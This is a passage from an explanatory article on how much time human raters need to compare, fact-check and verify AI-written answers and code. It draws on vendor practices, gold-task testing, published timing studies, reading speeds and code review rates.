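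The change concerned expertise, so raters may still have been able to skip a task because time was short. But lack of expertise and lack of time overlap in practice. Someone who can't program would have to spend an hour learning enough to find an error in code that a programmer may see at once. The old rule let that person leave the task to someone else, but now they have to submit something.

Google told TechCrunch, much as it had told Bloomberg in 2023, that raters also give feedback on style and format and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms. It added that the ratings, taken together, help to measure how well its systems work. This is a fair defence of asking a non-programmer whether an explanation of some code is easy to follow. It is a weaker defence if the rater also has to give a single overall score, since a clear explanation of broken code might then score highly.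 The note about missing expertise would help, as long as whoever uses the ratings reads it.

Andrew Lauzon, a senior rater at GlobalLogic, told the media organisation More Perfect Union that raters had instructions to ask Gemini about subjects they didn't know instead of researching them. He said the point was to "be done in five minutes" and collect as many data points as possible. Asking Gemini makes a short time limit easier to meet, but if Gemini also wrote the answer being judged, it may repeat its own mistake.

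### Paying by the hour

Some vendors think the pressure for speed is a problem for their clients too. Mercor argues that people who earn a fixed amount per task take shortcuts, rush through the instructions and do as little as they can without getting into trouble. They also choose easy tasks over hard ones, so the client gets too few hard examples. Mercor therefore recommends hourly pay, at least at the start of a project. It argues that saving 10% on each training example is small compared with the cost of retraining a model because of bad data.

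Mercor has a financial interest in this advice, because it takes a fixed percentage of what raters earn and so makes more money when they work longer. The argument could still be right, and Mercor admits that hourly pay gives raters less reason to be efficient. Its remedies include hiring people who find the work meaningful and monitoring each rater's time for "obvious outliers".

The last remedy, hourly pay, could bring some of the pressure back. A rater who takes twice as long as everyone else is still paid for the extra time, but may lose the job for being slow. The extra time is justified if the manager reviews the work and finds that the rater was checking sources, but if the manager sees only the times, hourly pay begins to resemble a target AET.

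Bonuses can have a similar effect. micro1 warns clients against using them carelessly when a project falls behind. In its example, a rater earns an extra $5 for each of the first ten tasks and $15 for each of the next ten. The company warns that such schemes make people rush, and that some may work 18 hours a day to reach the top tier. Bonuses based on time may instead encourage raters to work slowly.

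### Gold tasks

A client can also test directly for careless work with gold tasks, which are items with known answers that a vendor mixes in with ordinary ones so that raters don't know when they are being tested. Scale AI relied on gold tasks for the GPT-2 project. In its November 2019 announcement, Scale AI said it needed to maintain quality without having raters check one another's work, which would have been too slow for OpenAI. It had trusted raters create the hidden tasks, then used software to send them out and detect drops in quality. The system also filtered out people who did poor work.

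When a task has two options, a rater who picks at random has a 50% chance of passing each gold task. If the vendor requires nine correct out of ten, someone who guesses every time has about a 1% chance of passing, while someone who is right 95% of the time has about a 91% chance. Ten gold tasks would therefore catch nearly everyone who guesses, but would also wrongly flag about one in twelve raters who are 95% accurate.

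Gold tasks are less effective at catching a rater who skims both answers and picks the one that sounds better, because that rater passes whenever the better-sounding answer is also correct. To catch this shortcut, the vendor needs gold tasks in which the more convincing answer is wrong, such as one that cites a made-up guideline. Someone has to spend time confirming that the guideline doesn't exist before the vendor can use the task.

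Trusted raters may also share other raters' habits. In the GPT-2 project, OpenAI asked raters only to make sure that summaries were accurate. OpenAI found that the raters preferred sentences copied wholesale from the original text, and the model learned to copy. Copying is a safe way to be accurate, and a copied sentence is quick to check. If the people who wrote the gold tasks had judged summaries the same way, a rater who always chose the copied sentence would have passed those tasks.

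A demanding test can also make a short time budget harder to manage. One GlobalLogic worker in Texas told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that raters had to reach 97% accuracy, using instructions that didn't cover many of the AI responses they saw. A rater with that target and a short AET can lose work for being slow or for being wrong, so skipping hard tasks is the safest choice where the vendor still allows it.

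## How long do raters take when researchers measure it?

Researchers who have timed comparisons of AI responses report typical times from under a minute to about seven minutes. These figures measure how long raters took rather than how long they were allowed. They also come from research projects, where raters may feel less pressure than those whose vendor tracks their average time per task.

### One minute or seven

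*PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team mostly from Amazon Web Services, tested whether a language model could imitate an individual rater's choices. The researchers took 1,400 conversations from a public dataset by the AI developer Anthropic, half for judging helpfulness and half for harmlessness. Professional raters from an in-house annotation team read a conversation of three to five turns and two possible replies, then picked the more helpful (or more harmless) reply or marked the two as equal.

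Each half had 21 raters, who made 100 comparisons each. A comparison took 57 seconds on average for helpfulness and 56 for harmlessness, with medians of 47 and 48. The researchers timed each item from its start to the rater's final choice and subtracted idle pauses longer than 30 seconds.

Afterwards the raters watched a replay of their own session and explained their choices aloud. This took another 4.6 minutes per item for helpfulness and 5.1 for harmlessness, about five times as long as making the choices.

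CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, recorded much longer times. One language model wrote deliberately challenging questions about Yelp reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI research papers, and another wrote two long answers to each question, using the document as its source. The four raters took 419 seconds, almost seven minutes, to choose the better answer, and 455 seconds when they also highlighted the passages they liked or disliked and ticked their reasons.

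Giving reasons added 36 seconds in one study and almost five minutes in the other, probably because raters gave them at different points. A rater can highlight a bad sentence while reading it, but He and colleagues' raters had to go back through a task they had already finished and talk about it. CH-Wang and colleagues also suggest that their comparison was hard enough that raters had to work out their reasons anyway.

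### Why one comparison took seven times as long

The answers in the slower study were long. Raters highlighted about 115,000 words in 277 responses, or about 415 per response. Unless they often highlighted the same words twice, the average pair of answers was at least 830 words long. *Howzat?* (2024), a study of hints for novice programmers, cites an average reading speed of 238 words a minute for non-fiction. At that speed, reading both answers takes about three and a half minutes, leaving about the same amount of time for the question, the source document and the decision.

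At the same speed, a person can read about 225 words in 57 seconds. The raters in He et al. had to get through a conversation and two replies in that time, so either the texts were short or the raters skimmed.

People skim, so length explains differences in rating time less well than it seems to. In *Howzat?*, educators choosing the better of two hints took an average of 28 seconds when the pair totaled 100 words and 46 seconds when it totaled 500. Five times as much text took only 1.6 times as long. Reading 500 words at a normal speed would take more than two minutes, and the researchers concluded that participants probably weren't fully reading most of the hints.

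The material also differed in difficulty. CH-Wang and colleagues asked for questions that needed reasoning, synthesis or subjective judgment, and a careful rater had to check answers against the source document. He and colleagues, by contrast, limited the length of conversations to spare their raters effort, and kept only responses in which at least 60% of the words were on a list of common English words.

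Their instructions were also less demanding. Raters judged a single quality and could mark the replies as equal if they couldn't decide. In CH-Wang and colleagues' full task, raters also briefly explained their choice, although the 419 seconds for a plain comparison may not include the time spent explaining.

Finally, the two teams handled interruptions differently. A rater might read for 50 seconds, spend two minutes looking something up in another tab, and then take 20 seconds to decide. CH-Wang and colleagues' method would count this as 190 seconds, unless the comparison was unusual enough to discard. He and colleagues' method would probably treat the two minutes as idle and count 70 seconds.

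Nobody has given the same pairs to both groups, so it's unclear exactly how much each difference between the studies contributes to the sevenfold gap. Longer answers and the source document probably explain most of it. The timing method could matter as much only if He and colleagues' raters paused for minutes on most items, which seems unlikely for short everyday chats.

### What researchers leave out of the timings

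If a rater leaves a task open during an hour-long lunch, the recorded time for that comparison includes the hour. Researchers usually remove such records, which can lower the average considerably.

In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers judged AI-written legal work, such as client emails and analyses of court filings. They completed 3,069 evaluations. Yang and colleagues excluded 56 from the timing because their recorded times were over 30 minutes; the longest was 3,244 minutes, more than two days. The other 3,013 took 242 hours and 15 minutes, an average of 4.8 minutes each. Adding back only the longest excluded time would raise the average to 5.9 minutes.

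A median is much safer, because one absurd record barely moves it. But the choice between mean and median still matters once the absurd records are removed. In *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), people compared pieces of music, and the researchers discarded eight of 8,054 listening times for being over 500 seconds. The remaining times had a mean of 22.8 seconds and a median of 13.5. The median better describes a typical item, but the mean is the right figure for working out how many people to hire. A vendor that planned with the median would hire far too few.

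Trimming can also discard time that raters spent working. CH-Wang and colleagues dropped any time that was further from the median than 1.5 times the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the data. Suppose the middle half of the times runs from 300 to 500 seconds, with a median of 400. The interquartile range is 200, so the rule drops everything below 100 seconds and above 700. It would drop a time of 12 minutes whether the rater took a phone call or spent all 12 minutes checking an answer against its source.

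The 30-second rule used by He and colleagues has a similar weakness. A person reads about 120 words in 30 seconds, so someone who reads a long reply without touching the mouse could look idle, as with the tracking program that Salomons described. This error is especially damaging to estimates of checking time, because the time most likely to be missed is spent reading closely or searching elsewhere.

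Eye tracking can show that a motionless person is still reading. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) recorded users' gaze and mouse positions about every tenth of a second while they questioned language models and rated the responses. But the study required users to spend at least 90 seconds on that step and ask at least three questions, so its total times have a minimum that the users didn't choose.

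### Reading once, comparing three times

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels piece by piece. For the basic task, a rater read a passage of about 600 tokens, or some 450 words, and compared short summaries of it. The researchers estimated that reading the passage took 2.5 minutes and each comparison took 1.5 minutes.

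A rater who made one comparison per passage would therefore need four minutes. But raters typically saw three summaries of the same passage and compared them in all three possible pairs, so they read the passage once for three judgments:

(2.5 + 3 × 1.5) / 3 ≈ 2.3 minutes per comparison.

In practice the time was even shorter, at 1.8 minutes. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because a rater has to take in each summary only once, although it appears in two pairs, and because the third choice often follows from the other two. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C will presumably prefer A to C.

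Ranking three summaries produces three pairwise comparisons, and a vendor that counts judgments per hour would count them the same as three separate ones. They carry slightly less information, though, because three summaries can be ranked in only six orders. A ranking therefore gives up to log₂ 6, or about 2.58, bits, while three independent choices give up to 3 bits.

Wu and colleagues also say that a set of three comparisons generally takes 10 to 15 minutes. That is roughly three to five minutes per comparison, so the 1.8-minute figure shouldn't be treated as representative of the whole project.

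Their raters had an easier job than someone fact-checking a chatbot, because everything they needed was on the screen. They judged each summary only against the text the model had been given. In the later stages, which combined summaries into shorter ones, that text was itself a set of summaries, usually written by a model. Checking against the novel would have taken much longer, since raters took more than 12 hours on average to read a whole book.

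Yang and colleagues' lawyers also compared three documents in three pairs. They had to read two new documents for the first pair, one for the second, and none for the third. This helps explain why the median comparison took 1.92 minutes, against 4.73 minutes for scoring one document with a rubric.

Even so, 1.92 minutes is very quick. In half the comparisons, one document was at least 595 words longer than the other, and reading just those extra words at a normal speed would take two and a half minutes. The lawyers weren't short of time, either. The researchers encouraged them to spend no more than 20 minutes on an evaluation, and the typical comparison took about a tenth of that.

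An experienced lawyer may recognise good work quickly. Yang and colleagues made the documents at three levels of quality, and the lawyers picked the better one in 67% of comparisons, while rubric scores ranked the pair correctly in only 54%. But the better document was also longer in 99% of the pairs, so a lawyer could have done well by favouring length.

To test this, the researchers had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 comparisons after replacing the weaker document with a new version that was longer than the better one. The lawyers chose the better document 44% of the time, down from 70%. They may have used length as a shortcut, or the longer legal analyses may have contained more that was useful. The 1.92 minutes may therefore partly measure how long it takes to notice which document is longer.

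### Slow students and one fast reader

Some of the longest times come from students. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven undergraduates compared 60 pairs of AI-written stories of about 500 words each. They made six judgments per pair, on qualities such as empathy and narrative complexity, and had no facts to check. The median time was 5.2 minutes per pair, close to what reading 1,000 words and clicking six times should take.

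However, the fastest student took a median of 108 seconds and the slowest 418, on the same stories with the same instructions. With that much variation between raters, the seven minutes in CH-Wang and colleagues' study, which had only four raters, could easily have been five or nine with a different four.

Reading both stories in 108 seconds requires reading more than 500 words a minute. The researchers kept this student's judgments, noting that the student was an English major and professional reader who worked at a steady pace. Removing those judgments changed the overall results by less than two percentage points, while removing some slower students' judgments changed them by up to four points. These checks are reasonable, but they can't show that the student read every word. Agreement among the seven readers was little better than chance, so careless judgments would have been hard to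 tell from sincere ones.

In *EstLLM* (2026), 74 computer science students compared pairs of two-turn chats in Estonian. They had to read both chats fully and judge fluency, grammar, how well the model followed successive instructions, and either usefulness or correctness, before giving an overall preference. The median student finished 24 comparisons in 2 hours and 24 minutes, or six minutes each, including any breaks the timer recorded. Another 25 students signed up but didn't complete the task. If slower students were more likely to drop out, six minutes is an underestimate.

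Other studies report only an average time. For *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023), three of the researchers compared answers from ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, an open model, on four qualities including accuracy, and averaged three minutes per question. In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025), professional annotators averaged 45.2 seconds per example when they only had to say which response was better. Crowdworkers in *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) averaged 129.1 seconds to mark passages in a single text.

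| Study | Raters | What they compared | Time per comparison | How the researchers timed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 2021 | OpenAI's trained raters | Summaries of a passage of about 450 words | 1.8 minutes | Average, with three comparisons per passage |
| *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, 2023 | 3 researchers | Two chatbot answers, on four qualities | 3 minutes | Average |
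| *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, 2025 | 5 professionals | Two responses, simple choice | 45 seconds | Average |
| CH-Wang and colleagues, 2025 | 4 raters | Two long answers based on a document | 419 seconds | Logged, unusually long or short items dropped |
| He and colleagues, 2026 | 21 professionals per dataset | Two replies to a short conversation | 56–57 seconds (median 47–48) | Logged, pauses over 30 seconds removed |
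| Yang and colleagues, 2026 | 51 lawyers | Two legal documents | 1.92 minutes | Median, records over 30 minutes left out |
| *EstLLM*, 2026 | 74 students | Two two-turn chats, five judgments | About 6 minutes | Median total divided by 24 |
| *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, 2026 | 7 students | Two 500-word stories, six judgments | 5.2 minutes | Median of logged times |

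### Why researchers publish these times

Several of these papers make arguments that depend on how much time people spend. Wu and colleagues wanted to show that collecting comparisons was a quicker way to get training data than having people write summaries, which took about 6.5 minutes each including reading. He and colleagues weighed the value of spoken explanations against the effort of collecting them. CH-Wang and colleagues needed the timings to argue that highlighting takes almost no extra time. Published times therefore tend to come from tests of new rating methods, and routine commercial work may take quite different amounts of time.

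The earlier estimate of 118,000 hours for Llama 2's comparisons assumed five minutes each. The total would be about 22,000 hours at the speed of He and colleagues' raters and about 165,000 hours at the speed of CH-Wang and colleagues' raters.

The Digitive worker who had five minutes per task would have had four minutes left after one of He and colleagues' comparisons, and one minute left after a single comparison on Wu and colleagues' basic task. On CH-Wang and colleagues' long answers, the average rater took about two minutes longer than the worker's five-minute limit to make a choice.

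## Can a long answer be read and fact-checked in a few minutes?

Reading two 500-word answers once takes about four minutes, and checking a single claim in them can take another three, so a rater with five minutes can check very little. Some shortcuts help, and some judgments need no fact-checking, but fully checking two long answers is more likely to take an hour than a few minutes.

### Reading both answers

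In a 2019 meta-analysis, Marc Brysbaert of Ghent University found an average reading speed of 238 words a minute. The analysis covers 190 studies and 17,887 people who read for fun or comprehension (Warren, 2019, *Most comprehensive review to date finds the average person’s reading speed*).

Suppose a rater has to compare two responses of 500 words each:

1,000 words / 238 words per minute ≈ 4.2 minutes.

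A rater with three minutes, the shortest deadline for Google's Bard raters in 2023, gets only 214 words into the second response. A rater with five minutes finishes reading with 48 seconds left.

Some people read faster than this. SCOPE's *Does reading speed matter?*, an article on an education website, puts most adults between 175 and 300 words a minute for English non-fiction, so they would take 3.3 to 5.7 minutes to read the example.

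These times don't include reading the prompt and the project's instructions, or rereading any paragraphs. The rater also has to remember the first response well enough to compare it with the second, whereas Brysbaert excluded studies that asked people to memorise a text. A rater who reads every word probably needs more than 4.2 minutes.

### Splitting an answer into claims

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so researchers split it into separate claims and check each one. Min, Krishna and colleagues did this in *FActScore* (2023) with biographies written by three AI systems. People divided each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each contain one piece of information. One sentence about Ylona Garcia's appearances in three TV shows became eight facts, one of which was that a particular show was a TV show.

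The biographies averaged 111 to 155 words, depending on the system, and contained 26 to 41 facts, or about one fact for every four words. At that density, a 500-word response would contain roughly 110 to 135 facts.

Other methods give far fewer claims per response. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had a language model split answers to questions about misleading information from Japanese social media into claims that someone could check independently. Responses contained 11.3 claims on average, ranging from one to 24. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) judged whole sentences instead, and counted a sentence as unsupported if any part of it failed the check.

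There is no correct number of claims in an answer. Splitting it more finely means more claims to check but less time on each, so it would be a mistake to combine *FActScore*'s count with the minutes per claim from Niwa and colleagues, whose claims were much larger.

### How long does one claim take?

The fastest checkers worked on tiny pieces of text. In *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025), people checked about 350 claims an hour, or one every ten seconds. The answers averaged only 97 characters, and software had cut each one into four or five fragments, each counted as a claim. Every question also came with a Wikipedia page that contained the answer, so a checker could find the relevant passage once and then mark all the fragments. At that rate, a whole answer took about 45 seconds.

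*FActScore* reports how much fact-checking cost but not how long it took. Min and colleagues paid freelancers with fact-checking experience $15 to $25 an hour, and each biography cost $4 to check. If the $4 was all wages, checking a biography took 10 to 16 minutes, or about 17 to 28 seconds per atomic fact. At that rate, a 500-word biography would take 35 to 58 minutes.

These freelancers also had an easier search than most raters. They checked facts only against English Wikipedia, and they handled three biographies of the same person together to save time. Even so, some errors required reading a whole page. When a biography credited an actress with a film she wasn't in, no sentence on Wikipedia contradicted it, so the checker had to notice that the film was missing. Errors of this kind made up 23% of a sample of 30 from one of the systems.

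Niwa and colleagues' annotators took three minutes per claim. Three professionals each judged 1,952 claims, which took 294 hours in total. The researchers had already collected up to ten web pages for each claim, so the annotators didn't have to search, and they could stop reading once they could decide. The researchers had also removed PDFs, since documents of dozens of pages would have taken too long to read. Despite this help, 29% of the claims ended up labeled "not enough info".

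In a similar task for Bard, Google gave raters a few target sentences and their sources. Checking three sentences at three minutes each would take nine minutes, although Google's raters may have had fewer pages to read.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar time. Participants spent 2.53 minutes per claim when they had ten Wikipedia paragraphs to consult, and 1.01 minutes when they had a ChatGPT explanation instead. Reading all ten paragraphs would have taken nearly eight minutes, so people must have skimmed them or stopped early.

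People who have to find the evidence themselves take much longer. Fan, Piktus and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fact Checking Briefs*, gave crowdworkers a search bar and claims that professional fact-checkers had already investigated. The crowdworkers averaged 8.8 minutes per claim, including writing a justification of at least 20 words. Graduate students who volunteered for the same task took about twice as long and were more accurate.

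Fan and colleagues also cite an estimate that professionals need between 15 minutes and a day to check one claim. Professionals have a bigger job because they often look into alternative interpretations and write an article explaining their verdict. But some claims in AI answers take that long too. Huang and colleagues studied "deep research" reports, in which an AI system searches many sources and writes a long synthesis. They found that a difficult claim could take hours to resolve and that one report could contain hundreds of claims.

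### The total for two 500-word responses

The time for a complete check is the reading time plus the checking time:

total minutes = 4.2 + number of claims × minutes per claim.

The claim counts in this table are assumptions and cover both responses together. Twenty is close to the total for two responses at Niwa and colleagues' average. The times per claim are rounded measurements: ten seconds from Dentan and colleagues, one minute from Si and colleagues for checking with ChatGPT's explanations, three minutes from Niwa and colleagues, and 8.8 minutes from Fan and colleagues' crowdworkers.

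| Claims in both responses (assumed) | 10 seconds each | 1 minute each | 3 minutes each | 8.8 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.2 minutes | 10 minutes | 22 minutes | 57 minutes |
| 20 | 7.5 minutes | 24 minutes | 64 minutes | 3 hours |
| 40 | 11 minutes | 44 minutes | 2 hours 4 minutes | 5 hours 56 minutes |

All of these totals exceed five minutes. The ten-second column is unrealistic for long answers because it assumes the rater already has the right page open and the claims are only a few words long. The totals in the last column are probably too high, because Fan and colleagues' crowdworkers had to start a new search for every claim, while claims in the same answer often share a source.

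An hour is a reasonable estimate for checking 20 claims, at three minutes each. The estimate from *FActScore* is of the same order, at about 70 to 115 minutes for two 500-word biographies, though biographies are unusually full of facts. Stackhouse's estimate of ten minutes per task would be just about enough to read both responses in the example and check two claims.

### Can a rater take shortcuts?

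Skimming both responses would save a rater less than three minutes. At the pace of the educators who compared 500-word pairs of hints in *Howzat?*, it would take about a minute and a half, and checking 20 claims at three minutes each would still bring the total to more than an hour. However, raters rarely need to check everything to make a sensible choice.

Skimming also misses small errors. One AI biography in *FActScore* called a baseball player the league's Pitcher of the Year, when he had been Pitcher of the Week. Min and colleagues found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences contained both supported and unsupported facts, so a sentence that looks right at a glance can still contain a mistake. They also found more errors towards the end of the biographies, where a hurried reader is likely to pay least attention.

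It makes more sense to check only the claims on which the responses differ, because an error that appears in both doesn't affect which one is better. If each response has ten claims and they share seven, six claims are left to check, and the total falls from 64 minutes to 22. If those six form three direct contradictions, such as four days in the fridge against one day, one search may settle each pair, which would cut the total to 13 minutes.

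Checking only the claims on which two responses differ works well for comparisons, but the rater has to read both responses closely enough to notice the differences. It doesn't work if the project asks for a separate accuracy score for each response, because then a shared error matters.

A rater could also stop at the first serious error. In Niwa and colleagues' data, 21% of the claims that annotators could settle were false, or about four in 20. If the rater checks the claims in random order, the average number of checks needed to find the first of k false claims among n is

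(n + 1) / (k + 1).

If four of 20 claims are false, a rater who stops at the first false one needs 4.2 checks on average, and the whole job takes about 17 minutes at three minutes per check. With only one false claim it takes 36 minutes, and with none the rater has to check all 20, so stopping early saves the least time on good answers. Niwa and colleagues used answers from older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a rater today would probably have to look longer for an error. Finding an error in response A also doesn't settle which response is better, since B might contain a worse one.

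A rater could also check only the claims that directly answer the question. These made up a quarter of Niwa and colleagues' claims, so the rater would make five checks and need 19 minutes in total. However, only 70 of the 250 false claims were direct answers, so this method would have missed 72% of the errors. Most of the missed errors may have mattered less, but some could be serious. If someone asks whether they can take a drug with food, the dose is a supplementary detail, but a wrong dose could do more harm than a wrong answer to the question.

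Professional fact-checkers at publications are much more thorough. In *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking* (2022), they describe verifying every line of a story, starting with the claims that will take longest to check. A rater with a short time limit has good reason to start with the easiest claims and may never reach the hard ones.

Raters who already know the subject may not need to search, which would bring the total back to 4.2 minutes plus the time to decide. In *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023), professional fact-checkers also describe building expertise in a topic, and one says they first look for an earlier fact-check of the same claim. A rater who sees similar prompts every day could build expertise in the same way, but generalists may get a question about tax after one about medication.

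People's own knowledge is also less reliable than it feels. Participants in Si and colleagues' study judged 59% of claims correctly without evidence and 73% with Wikipedia paragraphs. Guessing would have given 50%. The claims were written to fool people, so raters would probably do better on ordinary ones.

Even experts miss errors when they check AI reports. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students to check reports on topics in which they had published, and hid test claims with known answers among the rest. Without AI assistance, the students judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Four in five test claims contained a planted error, so the students must have missed at least 24% of the planted errors, even if they wrongly rejected every true test claim. In an earlier pilot, Huang and colleagues found that people became slower and less accurate when a report was only slightly outside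 their specialism.

The facts a rater remembers may also be out of date. Niwa and colleagues judged that 46% of their questions had answers that could change over time, such as whether a regulator had approved a product.

Si and colleagues' participants were about as accurate with ChatGPT's explanations as those who read the Wikipedia paragraphs, and took less than half the time. But when the explanation was wrong, they were right only 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on correct ones, so they don't seem to have noticed the errors.

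A rater who combines shortcuts can sometimes do a useful check within five minutes. Skimming both responses takes a minute and a half. If the rater then spots one important contradiction and resolves it in three minutes, 30 seconds are left to choose between the responses. This works only if the two responses disagree about something that matters and the rater finds a good source quickly. In three minutes, the rater would only have time for half of that check.

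### Judging style instead of truth

If a rater only has to judge style, five minutes is tight but workable for the 500-word example, because reading leaves 48 seconds to choose. Three minutes is enough for shorter responses. Reading two responses of about 300 words each, for example, leaves 30 seconds to choose.

Many judgments about following instructions are just as quick. If the user asked for five bullet points, the rater can count them. But some instructions include a factual condition. If the user asked for three museums that open on Mondays, the rater can see at once whether the response lists three, but has to look up each museum's opening hours. At three minutes per museum, checking one response takes nine minutes.

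Judging style and accuracy separately is harder when a project asks for a single overall preference. A confident tone can make an answer seem more accurate, and *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) cites earlier research in which assertiveness skewed people's perception of how many factual errors a response had. A rater who has had time to judge only the style may therefore believe they have also judged the facts.

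## How long does it take to verify code?

Reading a 200-line change takes half an hour to an hour at the speeds that studies of code review recommend. A computer can often run the code's tests in seconds, so a rater with five minutes may find out whether the code passes. But code that passes its tests can still solve the wrong problem or break something the tests don't cover.

### What a check involves

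*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) includes a bug in the programming library stdlib among its examples of real tasks. Given "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", the library's function for splitting text into sentences wrongly returned each extra exclamation mark as a separate sentence.

Suppose an AI system writes a fix. The person checking it first has to work out what the function should do. The bug report also mentions "what??", but users type three dots as well, and someone has to decide whether the fix should cover those. The checker then reads the new code and any existing code it calls.

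A computer can then run the fix on the examples, rerun the project's existing tests to see whether anything else broke, and check the formatting. For a small function, all of this can take seconds.

Tests cover only the cases that someone thought of, though. Another stdlib function cuts up strings without splitting an emoji in half. According to *Research Update* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, the function's human author wrote 26 test cases. Some use emoji with skin tones, which computers store as several characters. Running the 26 cases is quick, but thinking to include skin tones requires knowing how computers handle text. An AI system can suggest test cases too, but then someone has to make sure they check for the right behaviour.

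The checker also has to look for security faults, such as code that hangs when a hostile user sends certain input, and judge whether the change fits the rest of the program. One programmer in Becker and colleagues' study said an AI model lacked the information that a particular line had to stay for an unusual case of backwards compatibility. A rater who has never seen the project would lack that information too.

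### Lines per hour

Software engineers usually measure review speed in lines of code per hour. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs. Individual reviewers who read at most 200 lines an hour found more than half of the defects. Speed still mattered after the researchers accounted for the programmers' ability.

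A study at Cisco arrived at a faster limit. Over ten months, 50 programmers reviewed every change to a conferencing product, while software logged the time spent, lines reviewed and defects found in 2,500 reviews. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* recommends reviewing no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour and concludes that above 1,000, the reviewer probably isn't looking at the code at all. The company that sold the reviewing software did the analysis, so it had an interest in showing that reviews work, but less obviously in recommending any particular speed.

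*The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) gives two code review speeds from one organisation. Programmers reviewing their own code covered over 700 lines an hour and found 14% of the defects, while colleagues reviewing it covered a little over 200 lines an hour and found 68%. The difference can't be attributed to speed alone, because a colleague may notice things that the code's author overlooks.

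People often inspect code faster than recommended. Inspectors in *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013) averaged about 630 lines an hour. The researchers describe this rate as high for the literature but consistent with industry experience. The line count included blank lines and comments, and checklists sent inspectors to particular parts of the code, so the true reading speed was probably lower.

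Here is what those speeds mean for a 200-line change:

| Review speed | Time for 200 lines | Lines reviewed in 5 minutes | In 15 minutes | In 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 lines an hour (Kemerer and Paulk's recommended maximum) | 60 minutes | 17 | 50 | All 200 |
| 400 lines an hour (lower end of Cisco's limit) | 30 minutes | 33 | 100 | All 200 |
| 630 lines an hour (measured in 2013) | 19 minutes | 53 | 158 | All 200 |
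| 1,000 lines an hour (Cisco's sign that nobody is reading) | 12 minutes | 83 | All 200 | All 200 |

To check 200 lines of code in five minutes, a rater would have to read 2,400 lines an hour, more than twice the speed at which review is considered ineffective in the Cisco analysis. Checking them in fifteen minutes means reading 800 lines an hour, which is still faster than the pace of the programmers who found 14% of the defects in their own code. Sixty minutes is enough, although a reviewer reading 200 lines an hour may still miss nearly half of the defects.

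Comparing two responses doubles the reading. At 200 lines an hour, a rater needs two hours to read two 200-line responses, but AgileConnection advises stopping after 60 to 90 minutes because concentration drops. Writing new tests would take extra time.

These speeds are rough guides. They come from code that people wrote, mostly long before chatbots. AI-written code may be quicker to read if it is tidy, or slower if it is wordy. Speed also depends on what the code does, since 200 lines of settings are much easier to check than 200 lines of encryption.

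### Why short changes take so long

Lines per hour is a poor measure for small changes, because checking three new lines may require reading 300 old ones first. The best evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark that tests whether AI models can fix real problems in open-source Python projects. It grades each fix by running tests.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how OpenAI had 93 Python programmers check whether 1,699 SWE-bench tasks were fair, with three people judging each task. Under OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, each programmer read the problem report, got to know the relevant code, and studied the original fix and its tests. They then scored how clear the report was and whether the tests would accept any reasonable solution, and justified each score in at least 100 characters. OpenAI kept 500 tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

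OpenAI didn't publish the time this took. Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) estimate in *SPICE* that it took 2,265.3 hours, which is 80 minutes per task, or about 27 minutes for each of the three programmers. Such a round average suggests that the estimate is based on an assumed time per task, not a measured one.

Oliva and colleagues' own experience is better evidence. Seven software engineering researchers applied the same criteria to 840 tasks from a similar dataset, with two people on each task. A task typically took 20 to 40 minutes, and the total of about 882 hours averages 31.5 minutes per person per task. Even with that much time, their agreement never reached the level they considered reliable.

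In a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks that METR later used, the original fixes changed only about 17 lines on average. At 200 lines an hour, reading those would take about five minutes. Oliva and colleagues worked on different tasks and judged the tests as well as reading the fix, so the comparison is inexact. Still, they must have spent most of their half hour on something other than reading the changed lines.

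They also needed up to two hours to get to know each new project. If a rater spends the full two hours and then does ten tasks on the same project, that adds 12 minutes to each, so a 30-minute task effectively takes 42. If every task comes from a different project, each one takes two and a half hours. A vendor can save a lot of checking time by sending each rater a batch of tasks from one project, although questions from a chatbot's users won't arrive grouped by project.

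Checking AI-written fixes took longer still in *SWE-Cycle* (2026). Three professionals, each with more than two years of Python experience, averaged one task an hour. They judged whether an automated judge had marked an AI agent's work correctly, and for just over half of the 946 cases they also scored the work on six dimensions. They had a known good fix for comparison and a log of what happened when the code ran, which a rater looking at a chatbot's answer may not have.

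### How long do programmers spend on AI-written code?

Becker and colleagues at METR recorded how programmers spend their time when they use AI. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. They labelled what the programmers were doing in the screen recordings, to within about ten seconds.

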